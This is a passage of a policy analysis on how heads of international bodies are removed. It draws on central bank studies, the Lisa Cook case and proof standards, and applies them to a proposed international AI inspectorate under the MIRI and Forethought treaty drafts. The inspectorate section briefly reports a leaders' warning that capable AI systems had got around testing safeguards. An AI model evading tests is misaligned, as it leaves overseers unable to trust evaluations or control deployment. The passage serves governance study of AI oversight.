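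Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2010), in *When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?*, collected data on governors' terms in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004, which let them distinguish governors who left early from those whose legal term had ended. Political instability, elections and high inflation all made replacement more likely. The link with elections looks political, but the link with inflation is harder to interpret, because a government may be dismissing a governor who has done the job badly.

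Vuletin and Zhu (2011) tried to separate these possibilities by looking at who replaced departing central bank governors. In *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One*, they studied about 40 countries between 1972 and 2006 and found that the link between turnover and inflation came mainly from early removals in which the government installed an ally. An inspectorate's members should probably worry less about a dismissal followed by an open election for the post than about one in which the government that led the campaign for removal also supplies the successor.

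More recent work looks at pressure short of dismissal. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, coded country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found pressure that a count of dismissals would mostly miss. Governments mainly pressed for looser monetary policy, and strong legal independence did not make a bank immune.

#### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

On 25 August 2025 President Trump told Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, that he was removing her, citing alleged mortgage fraud from before she took office, which she denies. By law a president can remove a governor only "for cause". On 9 September a district court ordered that Cook could stay while she challenged the removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026),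 decided on 29 June, left that order in place by five votes to four. The Court held that courts can review whether there is cause, that the word sets a "substantial threshold", and that Cook was entitled to notice of the evidence and a chance to respond before any removal. No court, including the Supreme Court, has finally ruled on whether the allegations amount to cause. The White House began again with a letter dated 5 August 2026 that gave Cook 21 days to respond, Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook* reported. It then set up a committee of Trump's chief economic adviser and two other Trump appointees. Cook has refused to appear before it, and her lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). In November both sides asked the district court to pause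 the case, Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. The committee's hearing is due on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

The law has so far kept Cook in office for more than 15 months after the president tried to remove her. That is a success for legal protection, but it depended on judges being willing to act early. The Congressional Research Service contrasts her case with that of Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission who also had statutory protection against dismissal. The justices let the president keep Slaughter out of office while her case continued, and they struck down the commission's removal protections as unconstitutional on the same day they ruled for Cook.

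The ruling also leaves a president a way to try again. If notice and a hearing before the president's own appointees are enough, the remaining protection is the limit courts set on what counts as cause. The Supreme Court wrote that the question is whether the accusation shows unfitness or is an attempt to get a "more congenial" replacement. That comes close to examining motive, which the EU Court of Justice did not need to do in the Latvian case and the ILO tribunal avoided in Bustani's.

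#### What national data can show about international posts

The central bank studies show that a removal clause does not enforce itself, and that early departures follow political events. Both points probably apply to international officials, though the size of the effect may differ. A national central bank governor usually faces one government that controls the police and can change the law. The head of an international body faces many governments. They need a treaty amendment to change the rules, and usually no single member can dismiss the head. However, a large contributor can threaten an international body's budget more easily than a finance minister can bankrupt a central bank.

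There appears to be no comparable data set on why the heads of international organisations leave early, and a useful one would be hard to build. The study of 137 countries over 35 years could draw on up to 4,795 country-years. The twelve UN agencies in the FAO's comparison would give only 420 agency-years over the same period, with perhaps a handful of forced departures. That is too few to separate the effect of a removal clause from the effects of money, scandal and personality.

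Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a removal. Strauss-Kahn and Dalli both resigned, so a data set that recorded only formal dismissals would miss them, but one that counted every early resignation would include people who left because they were ill or had found a better job.

Even a good data set could mislead, because states may write the strictest clauses for the posts that governments most want to control, which would make strict clauses look ineffective. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know when each head was due to leave, when and why they actually left, what the removal rule was, and whether any government had threatened the budget. They would also need some measure of what the official did in office, because data on departures alone would not reveal whether a head avoided dismissal by obeying the largest contributor.

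### What different standards of proof would do to the same case

Suppose the head of an inspectorate with 100 member states is accused of taking €40,000 from a chemical company. A former assistant, whom the head once refused a promotion, has signed a statement describing the payment. Bank records show that the head deposited €38,000 in cash nine days after the alleged payment. An inspection of the company's plant was postponed that month. The head says the money came from selling a boat and has a receipt, but nobody can find the buyer. The company denies paying. Six large contributors say they no longer trust the head.

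This evidence would probably be enough to bar the head from work under the "sufficient indications" test from the Latvian case. Bribery is clearly serious, and the statement, the deposit and the postponed inspection all point towards it. Latvia had given the EU Court of Justice no comparable evidence.

The charge would probably fail if it had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt. People do sell boats for cash, the assistant has a grudge, and inspectors postpone visits for ordinary reasons. The ILO tribunal asks whether the organisation could properly have found the charge proved beyond reasonable doubt, rather than retrying the facts itself, and it accepts that several pieces of indirect evidence can be enough together. The organisation might therefore win if it had shown the receipt to be a forgery, but probably not if it merely disbelieved it.

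Governments voting on confidence need not consider the boat. The result depends on which governments vote and how the rules count their votes. If the organisation used the chemical weapons inspectorate's rule and 60 of its 100 members abstained, 27 votes would be enough to remove the head.

Changing the facts shows where the tests differ most.

| Facts | Sufficient indications | Beyond reasonable doubt | Loss of confidence |
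|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Probably met | Probably not met | Depends on the vote |
| The buyer appears and confirms the sale | Probably not met | Not met | Governments can still remove the head |
| A recording captures the head agreeing to the payment | Met | Probably met | Removal very likely |
| No bribery allegation, but the six contributors dislike the inspection plans | Not met | Not met | Governments can still remove the head |

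Supporters of judicial removal fear the situation in the last row, while supporters of removal by member states worry about the first, because a head who may well be corrupt would stay in charge of inspections.

#### How certain should the decision-maker be?

Part of this disagreement is about which mistake does more harm. Let *p* be the probability that the official is guilty, *I* the harm from removing an innocent official and *G* the harm from keeping a guilty one. Removal does less expected harm than keeping the official when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *I*, or equivalently when

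*p* > *I* / (*I* + *G*).

If removing an innocent inspector is nine times as harmful as keeping a guilty one, governments should be at least 90% sure of guilt before removing an inspector. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, anything over 50% is enough. If keeping a guilty inspector is three times as harmful as removing an innocent one, 25% is enough.

Supporters of judicial removal tend to think *I*, the harm from dismissing an innocent official, is very large, because other officials notice an unjust dismissal and become more cautious. Supporters of removal by states think more about *G*, the harm from keeping a guilty one, such as harassment of staff or governments ending their cooperation with an inspectorate. Both are hard to measure. Evidence that inspectors become more timid after a colleague's dismissal would support a higher standard of proof, and evidence that staff stop reporting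 misconduct after a failed case would support a lower one.

The formula leaves out confidence votes in which nobody alleges misconduct. The only defence an official can prepare against such a vote is to keep enough governments happy.

Karnavas points out that the UN normally applies an intermediate standard when misconduct could end in dismissal. It requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which is less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The UN's appeal tribunal has expressly rejected the ILO tribunal's higher standard because disciplinary cases are not criminal ones. In the invented case, whether the evidence met the UN standard would probably depend on the boat receipt.

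Lawyers disagree about whether the International Criminal Court had to use the highest standard of proof in Khan's case. Heller argues that it did, because the ILO tribunal hears the Court's employment disputes. Karnavas replies that the Court's own review of its internal justice system treated the removal of elected officials as outside the tribunal's competence. He adds that the Court's disciplinary boards can permanently ban defence lawyers, apparently without applying the criminal standard.

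Karnavas is right that the rules do not clearly impose the criminal standard on states. But Heller's position is safer in practice, because if the ILO tribunal did agree to hear a removed Prosecutor, it might well apply its usual standard, and an organisation that had used a lower one could lose. The tribunal could settle the question by ruling on such a case, but states could settle it sooner by writing a standard into the rules before the next accusation, when none of them knows which official it will help.

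### What delay costs

Supporters of removal by states often say an organisation cannot wait for a court. They must believe that political procedures are usually faster and that the time saved is worth the extra mistakes. Supporters of courts can accept a slow final judgment if judges can protect the official, or the organisation, in the meantime. A divided procedure needs both the court and the member states to act, so its supporters must believe that deadlines can keep the total delay tolerable.

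| Official | Start | End | Days | Position in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimšēvičs, Bank of Latvia | Ban from work, 19 February 2018 | EU Court of Justice annuls the ban, 26 February 2019 | 372 | Barred from work |
| Bustani, chemical weapons inspectorate | Dismissal, 22 April 2002 | ILO tribunal's ruling, 16 July 2003 | 450 | Out of office |
| Khan, International Criminal Court | Allegations become public, 24 October 2024 | States vote to remove him, 24 July 2026 | 638 | At work for 206 days, then on leave or suspended for 432 |

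These figures do not show that the EU Court of Justice was the fastest, because they measure different periods. Rimšēvičs's and Bustani's run from when they lost the power to do their jobs to a court ruling. Khan's runs from the public allegations to his loss of office, so it includes the investigation but no court case. Starting instead from the first report made to the International Criminal Court's oversight office would make his figure 812 days.

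Comparing the same stages is fairer. Latvia's investigators barred Rimšēvičs from work four days after receiving the written accusations. The chemical weapons inspectorate's members dismissed Bustani 53 days after the United States asked him to resign. Khan went on leave 206 days after the allegations became public. An independent ruling then took more than a year for both Rimšēvičs and Bustani, and Khan still had none when the vote took place. If Khan filed a complaint at the October 2026 deadline and the ILO tribunal took as long as it did over Bustani's, it would rule around October 2027.

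Most of the delay in removing an official seems to come from finding out what happened, whether states or judges take the final decision. States acted quickly against Bustani because nobody investigated the accusations first. States also had the last word in Khan's case, but it took much longer, with the UN investigation alone taking thirteen months. Skipping the investigation saves time before a removal, but litigation afterwards can add to the delay.

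Courts can also act quickly on temporary questions. After the ECB sued, the Vice-President of the EU Court of Justice took 108 days to let Latvia's central bank send a substitute to the ECB. In Cook's case, the district court protected her position 15 days after the removal letter, although the Supreme Court did not confirm that this was allowed until the following June. An official protected this early can keep working, and nobody has to decide later whether to displace a successor.

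Early protection can do harm if the official turns out to be guilty. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, an earlier dispute over two other US officials, the justices thought that letting a removed officer keep exercising power posed a greater risk to the government than keeping the officer out posed to the officer. The Congressional Research Service notes that they also wanted to avoid repeated removals and reinstatements. For an inspectorate, this balance depends on what the official could do in the meantime. A head who can destroy evidence or punish witnesses is more dangerous than one of seven voting members of the Federal Reserve's board.

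Finding out whether the procedure could be faster without causing more mistakes would require organisations to publish the dates of each stage. At present, outsiders can usually tell when a case began and ended, but not how long investigators waited for documents or how long governments left a finished report unread.

### Paid suspension with a deputy in charge

Suspending the official on full pay and letting a deputy run the organisation looks like a good compromise. The accused cannot interfere with witnesses, work continues, and an innocent official can return without losing income. Weaker evidence can also justify suspension, because wrongly suspending someone for a month does much less harm than wrongly removing them.

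Putting Khan's two deputies in charge of the Prosecutor's office kept the International Criminal Court working. BIICL reports that the office had 13 investigations and one preliminary examination under way after his removal. But having deputies in charge does not remove the pressure. The United States sanctioned both of them about three months after they took over.

An acting head also has a weaker position than an elected one. A deputy who hopes to get the post has a reason to please the governments that will fill it, and one who expects the head to return may put off difficult decisions. Either behavior might satisfy governments that dislike an investigation. Paying the accused official's salary does not prevent this.

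A long suspension can also amount to removal, as Corcoran's nearly did at the European Patent Office. Khan's leave and suspension lasted 432 days, which is about 13% of a nine-year term and would be about 30% of a four-year one.

A suspension should therefore require more evidence the longer it lasts. A credible signed statement might justify the first few weeks, while a suspension approaching a year should need nearly as much proof as a removal. The English barristers' regulator has a similar safeguard. When it suspended Khan's licence to practise in June 2026, an independent panel had to review the decision within four weeks, according to FIDH. An international organisation could require an outside judge to review a suspension at fixed intervals, and could let it lapse if investigators had no new evidence.

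A strict limit would sometimes return an official to work too soon. If Khan's absence had been a suspension limited to six months, it would have ended about three weeks before the UN investigators delivered their report. He would again have been the superior of the staff who had accused him when the evidence arrived. Letting a judge extend the limit for a stated reason would avoid this, provided that slow work by the investigators did not count as a reason.

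Another safeguard would be to pause the official's term during a suspension and add the lost time back if the case failed. Governments could then no longer remove an inspector by waiting for the term to run out. This would complicate the election of a successor and would sometimes give extra time to an official whose guilt nobody could prove. But it would let an inspector who had lost two years of a four-year term make up the missed inspections, which full pay alone cannot do.

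## Removing the head of an international AI inspectorate

At the start of December 2026, no worldwide body had the power to inspect advanced AI development. The EU comes closest at regional level, because its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market. But the Commission acts as a market regulator and has no right to check what governments outside the EU are building.

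Governments have started to discuss a global inspectorate. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), warned that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards. It asked UN members to "consider" a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities passed agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The United States and China did not sign.

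Other efforts are no further along. Britain wants a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for incident reporting and independent safety checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. In Washington, AI executives and President Trump signed a commitment on 29 September that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) objects that no public authority would receive reports or impose sanctions.

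*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, found that technical methods for checking AI commitments vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Rules for removing an inspectorate's head exist only in proposals, and most of those barely cover the subject.

### What the proposals provide

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs and put large clusters of AI chips under monitoring. A Director-General would head the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate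 the checks. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would appoint the Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once.

The article has one sentence on removal: "The Executive Council can recall the Director-General." It gives no grounds for recall and does not mention a hearing, a court, suspension or an acting head. This is political removal without a required ground, but the drafters may not have chosen it deliberately. They left many details to later annexes, and *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version, describes its writers as "not well-versed in international law".

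The Council's voting rule matters more than the sentence that allows recall. Decisions that the Council initiates need consensus, so presumably neither the United States nor China could recall the Director-General alone. The Director-General would be much better protected against one angry government than the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate was in 2002. But in the most dangerous case, where a Director-General was secretly helping one of the two powers, that power could block the recall. Each new Council member would also get a veto, which would make a guilty Director-General harder to remove.

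Appointments also require consensus, so either power could block a second term. A Director-General who wanted one would have to satisfy both powers by the end of the fourth year.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a treaty for a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. The project would also approve and oversee its members' largest training runs. The draft includes a board of governors but no chief official, and it has no provision for removal. Votes would depend on equity, of which the United States would hold 52%, and most decisions would need a simple majority. Some major decisions would need two-thirds, but dismissing someone is not among them. If the project did appoint a chief official and treated removal as an ordinary decision, the United States could dismiss that person without any other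 country's support.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes an international network of AI safety institutes with authority to pause AI development if the risks are unacceptable. Such a network might have no single head worth removing, much as Schabas wants several prosecutors to share important decisions at the International Criminal Court. But safety institutes are usually national bodies, so each government might be able to replace the person checking its own companies.

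### What is different about this post

An AI inspectorate's findings would often concern the states with the most computing power. Under MIRI's draft, the two states most worth inspecting would also choose the inspectorate's head, set its budget and pay for it. The United States, which had one vote among many in the chemical weapons inspectorate, would have one of two votes on the proposed Council and would pay half the costs if the two states contributed equally.

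Each Council member could also veto the technical body's decisions, which might reduce the temptation to remove its head. A government that disliked a new limit on training could block it instead. A veto is less useful against a finding, such as the discovery of a hidden data centre, because other governments would still know about it.

Much of the evidence would be secret. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the United States and China would verify compliance with their own intelligence services as well as through the joint body, which would also collect confidential reports from whistleblowers. A finding against a state could therefore rest partly on a rival's satellite images or intercepted messages. An accusation against the head could rest partly on the same kinds of evidence, and the intelligence service that supplied it might refuse to reveal how it got the information.

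A compromised head could do irreversible harm. The inspectorate could ask for copies of a model in training, including the final version. These copies contain the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with the weights and the right hardware can run or modify the model. Inspectors could not take data out of the training facility, which would limit theft there, but the draft does not specify who inside the inspectorate could open the copies it received. A corrupt head could also expose whistleblowers or take a bribe to overlook a violation.

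A gap in inspections could matter within weeks. The draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100 chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week. At that rate, 1,600 chips would reach the prohibited level in about a week. In a month they would perform roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as the paper gives for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. At the paper's 2025 prices, the 1,600 chips would cost around $50 million, which most governments could afford.

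However, a dispute over the head need not stop inspections. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would approve each monitored training run, the Council would approve short-notice inspections, and both countries' intelligence services would keep watching. But proposals to change technical definitions and safeguards would go through the Director-General, who could also tighten training limits for thirty days in an emergency. If the post were vacant and there were no acting head, nobody would clearly have those powers.

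### Four accusations

How well each of the three removal procedures would work depends heavily on the accusation. The comparison below uses the version of the divided procedure that Schabas proposes, in which judges must find that a ground for removal exists before states can vote.

| Accusation | Court | Vote by states | Judges, then states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven corruption | Removes the head, perhaps slowly | Quick, unless a state that benefited can block it | Removes the head if states accept the finding |
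| Pretext after an unwelcome finding | Rejects a false charge | Depends on the accuser's influence | Accuser must persuade both |
| Classified evidence | Rejects the charge if judges cannot see the evidence | States vote largely on trust | Same difficulty as a court |
| Honest but incompetent head | Often has no ground for removal | Can replace the head | Depends on how the treaty defines the grounds |

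#### Proven corruption

Suppose bank records and a confession show that the head took money from an AI company and postponed inspections of its data centres. Member states could vote without much further investigation, but the company's home state may have benefited from the postponements, and under a consensus rule it could keep the head in office. A court has no such interest, and it could also rule quickly if the head did not dispute the facts.

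A procedure divided between judges and states has the same weakness as a vote if removal still requires states to act after the judges' finding. The treaty could avoid this by making removal automatic a month after the finding unless states vote to keep the head. A state that wanted to protect a corrupt official would then have to persuade other states to vote with it, instead of just withholding its own consent.

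#### A pretext

In the second case, the head reports that a government laboratory has carried out a prohibited training run. Three weeks later, that government accuses the head of claiming false travel expenses. A court would reject an invented charge. If the head had made false claims for small sums, the judges would have to decide whether they were serious enough for removal. The EU Court of Justice's handling of Édith Cresson suggests that a court can find a breach without imposing a penalty.

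With a two-member Council, the accused government's rival would probably protect the head, since the finding helps the rival. But this protection is unreliable. The rival might stop protecting the head in return for a trade concession, or both powers might want the head gone because the inspectors had found violations in both countries. A head who stayed in office thanks to one power would also look partisan the next time the inspectorate accused the other.

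The divided procedure works best here, because the accuser has to persuade judges as well as governments. The head would still be vulnerable if the accuser could get a long suspension while the case went on.

#### Classified evidence

In the third and hardest case, an intelligence service says it intercepted a message in which the head offers model weights to a foreign government, but refuses to show anyone the original. The head says the message is a forgery. Judges who followed the Latvian ruling would leave the head in office for lack of evidence, and if the accusation were true, the weights would remain at risk.

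Delegations would be even less able to judge. The accusing government might show the message privately to its allies, while other states would have to decide whether they trusted its intelligence service. The vote would then mostly reflect alliances. A divided procedure would help only if the judges could see the original message and question the people who had obtained it.

No procedure is likely to decide this case reliably, so it makes more sense to limit the harm a guilty head could do. The inspectorate could cut off the head's access to all model weights within hours of a credible report. This needs much less proof than suspension, because the head can still supervise inspections, appoint staff and report to states without that access. Requiring two officials from different countries to approve every copy of the weights would also make this kind of accusation less frightening.

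#### An honest but incompetent head

In the last example, the head has done nothing dishonest but runs the inspectorate badly. Inspections are late, experienced staff are leaving, and the inspectors have missed a large undeclared cluster of chips. This is the strongest case for removal by vote. If the treaty allowed removal only for serious misconduct, a court would have to leave the head in place, perhaps for three more years. Judges are also poorly placed to say whether someone else would do the job better.

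A government that wanted to remove the head for other reasons would also complain about management. Many of the American complaints in 2002 concerned management, and some of them were true. One remedy is to let states remove a head for persistent failure, but only after an outside auditor has confirmed the failure against measures fixed in advance, such as the share of planned inspections completed. The auditor would also have to record how much of the failure came from unpaid dues or denied access, because a state could otherwise cause poor results and then blame the head for them.

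### An illustrative calculation

Whether a court or a member-state vote makes fewer harmful mistakes depends partly on how many accusations are true. Suppose a vote leaves a guilty head in office 10% of the time and removes an innocent one 40% of the time, while a court leaves a guilty head in office 30% of the time and removes an innocent one 5% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

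If half of 100 accusations were true, the vote would keep five guilty heads and remove 20 innocent ones. The court would keep 15 guilty heads and remove two or three innocent ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the court does better, with 17 or 18 mistakes to the vote's 25.

To find where the advantage changes, let *p* now be the share of accusations that are true, with *G* and *I* again the harm from keeping a guilty head and from removing an innocent one. The expected harm for each accusation is:

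- vote: 0.10 × *p* × *G* + 0.40 × (1 − *p*) × *I*
- court: 0.30 × *p* × *G* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*) × *I*

The court does less harm when

0.20 × *p* × *G* < 0.35 × (1 − *p*) × *I*.

If *G* and *I* are equal, this becomes 0.55 × *p* < 0.35, so the court does better when fewer than about 64% of accusations are true. If keeping a guilty head is twice as harmful as removing an innocent one, it becomes 0.75 × *p* < 0.35, and the threshold falls to about 47%. If removing an innocent head is twice as harmful as keeping a guilty one, the threshold rises to about 78%.

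If the court and the member states made mistakes independently, a divided procedure that required both to agree on removal would remove only 2% of innocent heads but keep 37% of guilty ones. If removing an innocent head and keeping a guilty one were equally harmful, the divided procedure would do best when fewer than 30% of accusations were true, the court when between 30% and 64% were true, and the vote above that. In practice, the judges and the states would often make the same mistakes, so the divided procedure's results would be closer to the court's.

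The share of accusations that are true also depends on the procedure. A government that wants to remove an honest head has more reason to make a false accusation when the chance of success is 40% than when it is 5%. Voting would therefore tend to attract false accusations, the kind it handles worst. But staff with a true complaint might stay silent if they knew that a court cleared three in ten guilty heads.

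#### Adding delay

The calculation so far treats both decisions as immediate. Suppose instead that the head has two years left in office, the states vote at once and the court takes longer. Suppose also that the harm from either mistake builds up evenly over the two years, and that both are equally harmful overall. The table gives the share of true accusations below which the court still does better.

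| Time the court takes | Head keeps working | Head suspended |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 64% | 64% |
| Six months | 49% | 47% |
| Twelve months | 41% | Never |

If the case takes twelve months and the head stays in office during it, the 70% of guilty heads whom the court removes each do half the possible harm first. This adds 0.35 to the original 0.30, so the expected harm from a true accusation rises to 0.65 when the court decides. The expected harm from a false accusation falls from 0.05 to 0.025, because an innocent head whom the court removes loses one year instead of two.

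Suspension reduces the harm from a true accusation to 0.15, because a guilty head returns to work only if the court wrongly clears them, and then for only one year. But the 95% of innocent heads whom the court clears each lose half of their remaining time to the year-long suspension. This raises the expected harm from a false accusation to 0.525, compared with 0.40 for the vote, so the court now does more harm than the vote whether the accusation is true or false.

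That result assumes that a month under an acting head is as harmful as a month after a wrongful removal. If a capable acting head halved that harm, the court would again do better whenever fewer than about 71% of accusations were true. Much of the case for judicial removal therefore depends on who runs the inspectorate in the meantime.

### What a drafter has to decide

#### Grounds and accusers

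A treaty that allows removal only for serious misconduct will leave incompetent heads in place, while one that allows it for loss of confidence will encourage governments to use pretexts. Four grounds would cover the cases above: serious misconduct, inability to do the job, deliberate or reckless disclosure of protected material, and persistent failure confirmed by an outside auditor. The treaty could also state that the content of an inspectorate's finding is never a ground for removal. Judges could then dismiss an accusation that was openly about a finding, though a government could still invent another reason.

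If only states can start a removal case, an inspector who sees the head take a bribe has to find a government willing to bring one. Under MIRI's draft, whistleblowers would report to the technical body, which is sensible when they are reporting a state but not when they are reporting that body's own head. Staff would need a way to report the head to an investigator whom the head could not dismiss.

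It would be better to let any state accuse the head, even one the inspectors are investigating, but to bar a state from voting on the case if it was the subject of a recent finding. If states under investigation could not make accusations, a corrupt head could silence a critic by opening an investigation. With a two-member Council, barring one member would leave the other to decide alone, which is another reason to involve judges or more states.

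#### The court

Existing courts are poorly suited to removing the head of an inspectorate. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, so neither the head nor the inspectorate could be a party. The ILO Administrative Tribunal can hear a dismissed official's complaint, but normally after the official has left office.

The states could model a new panel on ordinary arbitration. The United States and China might each name a third of a list of judges, and those judges would jointly choose the rest from other countries. Judges for each case would be drawn by lot, with at least one from each third. To make the judges harder to pressure, the states would fill the list before any accusation and give them single terms. A fund set up in advance could pay the panel, so that neither power could stop a case by withholding its contribution.

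#### Secret evidence

Britain and Canada partly address the problem of secret evidence with special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who see the evidence and argue for the accused. They usually cannot discuss it with the accused, which makes it hard to find out, for example, that the head was on a plane when a message was sent. In an international version, the state that owned the evidence would also want to choose who could see it, and a head accused by American intelligence would be unlikely to trust an advocate cleared only by the US government.

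The treaty could require the accusing state to give the head a summary detailed enough to answer, including what the head supposedly did and when. Judges could rely on secret evidence to cut off the head's access to model weights or to order a short suspension, but not as the main basis for removal. This would sometimes leave a guilty head in office because an intelligence service preferred to protect its source. But allowing removal mainly on secret evidence would let any government with an intelligence service remove the head by making a claim that nobody could check.

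#### Suspension and an acting head

Suspending the head and revoking their access to model weights should be separate decisions, because losing access does little harm to an innocent person. One judge could order a suspension within days. A panel could then review it every 60 days and end it if investigators had made no progress.

The states should choose the acting head at the start of each term, before anyone knows which government will gain from a suspension. Choosing a deputy from a country outside the Council would look less like a victory for either power. The treaty would need to give the deputy all the head's powers, including the power to set emergency limits on training, and provide that inspections already planned go ahead without further approval. Barring the deputy from the permanent post for some years would remove one reason to please the governments that fill it, though it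 might also discourage good candidates.

#### Deadlines and reinstatement

MIRI's draft sets short deadlines for other matters. States would have five days to answer an inquiry in a dispute, and 120 days to find their large chip clusters and move them into declared facilities. A removal case as long as the Latvian governor's, which took 372 days, would be very slow by comparison and would use up a quarter of a four-year term. Investigators might instead have 90 days, judges 60 and states 30, or about six months in total. In the calculation above, the court keeps much of its advantage if a case takes six months but loses most of it if the case takes a year.

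A deadline gives one side a reason to delay, whatever happens when it passes. If the case lapses, a guilty head will try to slow it down. If removal follows automatically, the accusing government will withhold documents and wait. The panel could deal with this by granting a side an extension only for delay the other side caused.

Reinstatement depends mostly on timing, because a court can rarely return an official to a post that a successor already holds. If the treaty prohibited a permanent appointment until the court ruled, the post would still be open to a head who won the case. The treaty could also extend the head's term by the months lost.

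### If a powerful state leaves or stops paying

A sceptic will object that the removal procedure matters little for an AI inspectorate. If the United States or China were determined to get rid of the head, it could stop paying, shut inspectors out or leave the treaty, and no court could force it to return. The two countries host so much of the world's AI development that an inspectorate missing either one might hardly be worth having. On this view, a strict removal clause might even do harm, because a government that could not replace a head it distrusted might leave altogether.

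The objection is correct about a state that has already decided to leave. It is weaker for a government that is merely annoyed, because leaving has much more serious consequences than dismissing an official. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and the departing state must cooperate while the others ensure it does not keep the capacity to build superhuman AI. Only members could operate large clusters of AI chips, and the remaining members could respond with sanctions. A state might ignore all this, but its rival would then have a strong reason to resume its own prohibited training. Few governments would accept these consequences to be rid of one inspector, but many might try to remove one by a quiet vote if the treaty allowed it.

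Withholding money is a more serious threat because it is easy to do and to reverse, and the prospect probably influenced some votes in 2002. A reserve equal to a year's budget, paid in when the treaty began, would let the members wait for a judgment. It would not last through a long dispute, and the two powers would have to agree to pay it before either knew which head of the inspectorate it would protect.

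The clause also limits what a large contributor can gain by threatening to withhold its payments. If member states can dismiss the head at will, the contributor can stop paying, demand a vote, and resume payments the day after it is held. If a judge must make a finding first, member states can truthfully answer that they have no power to comply. The contributor can still punish the inspectorate, but it cannot be sure that this will get the head replaced.

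A strict clause could drive a state out of the treaty, and that risk is harder to answer. It would be greatest if a major power had lost trust in the head for good reasons that nobody could prove, such as a suspected leak known only from intelligence. Cutting off the head's access to weights would meet part of the concern. The treaty could also let the Council end the head's term early by consensus, without finding fault, as long as the judges confirmed that the request did not follow an adverse finding and the head received full pay for the remaining years.
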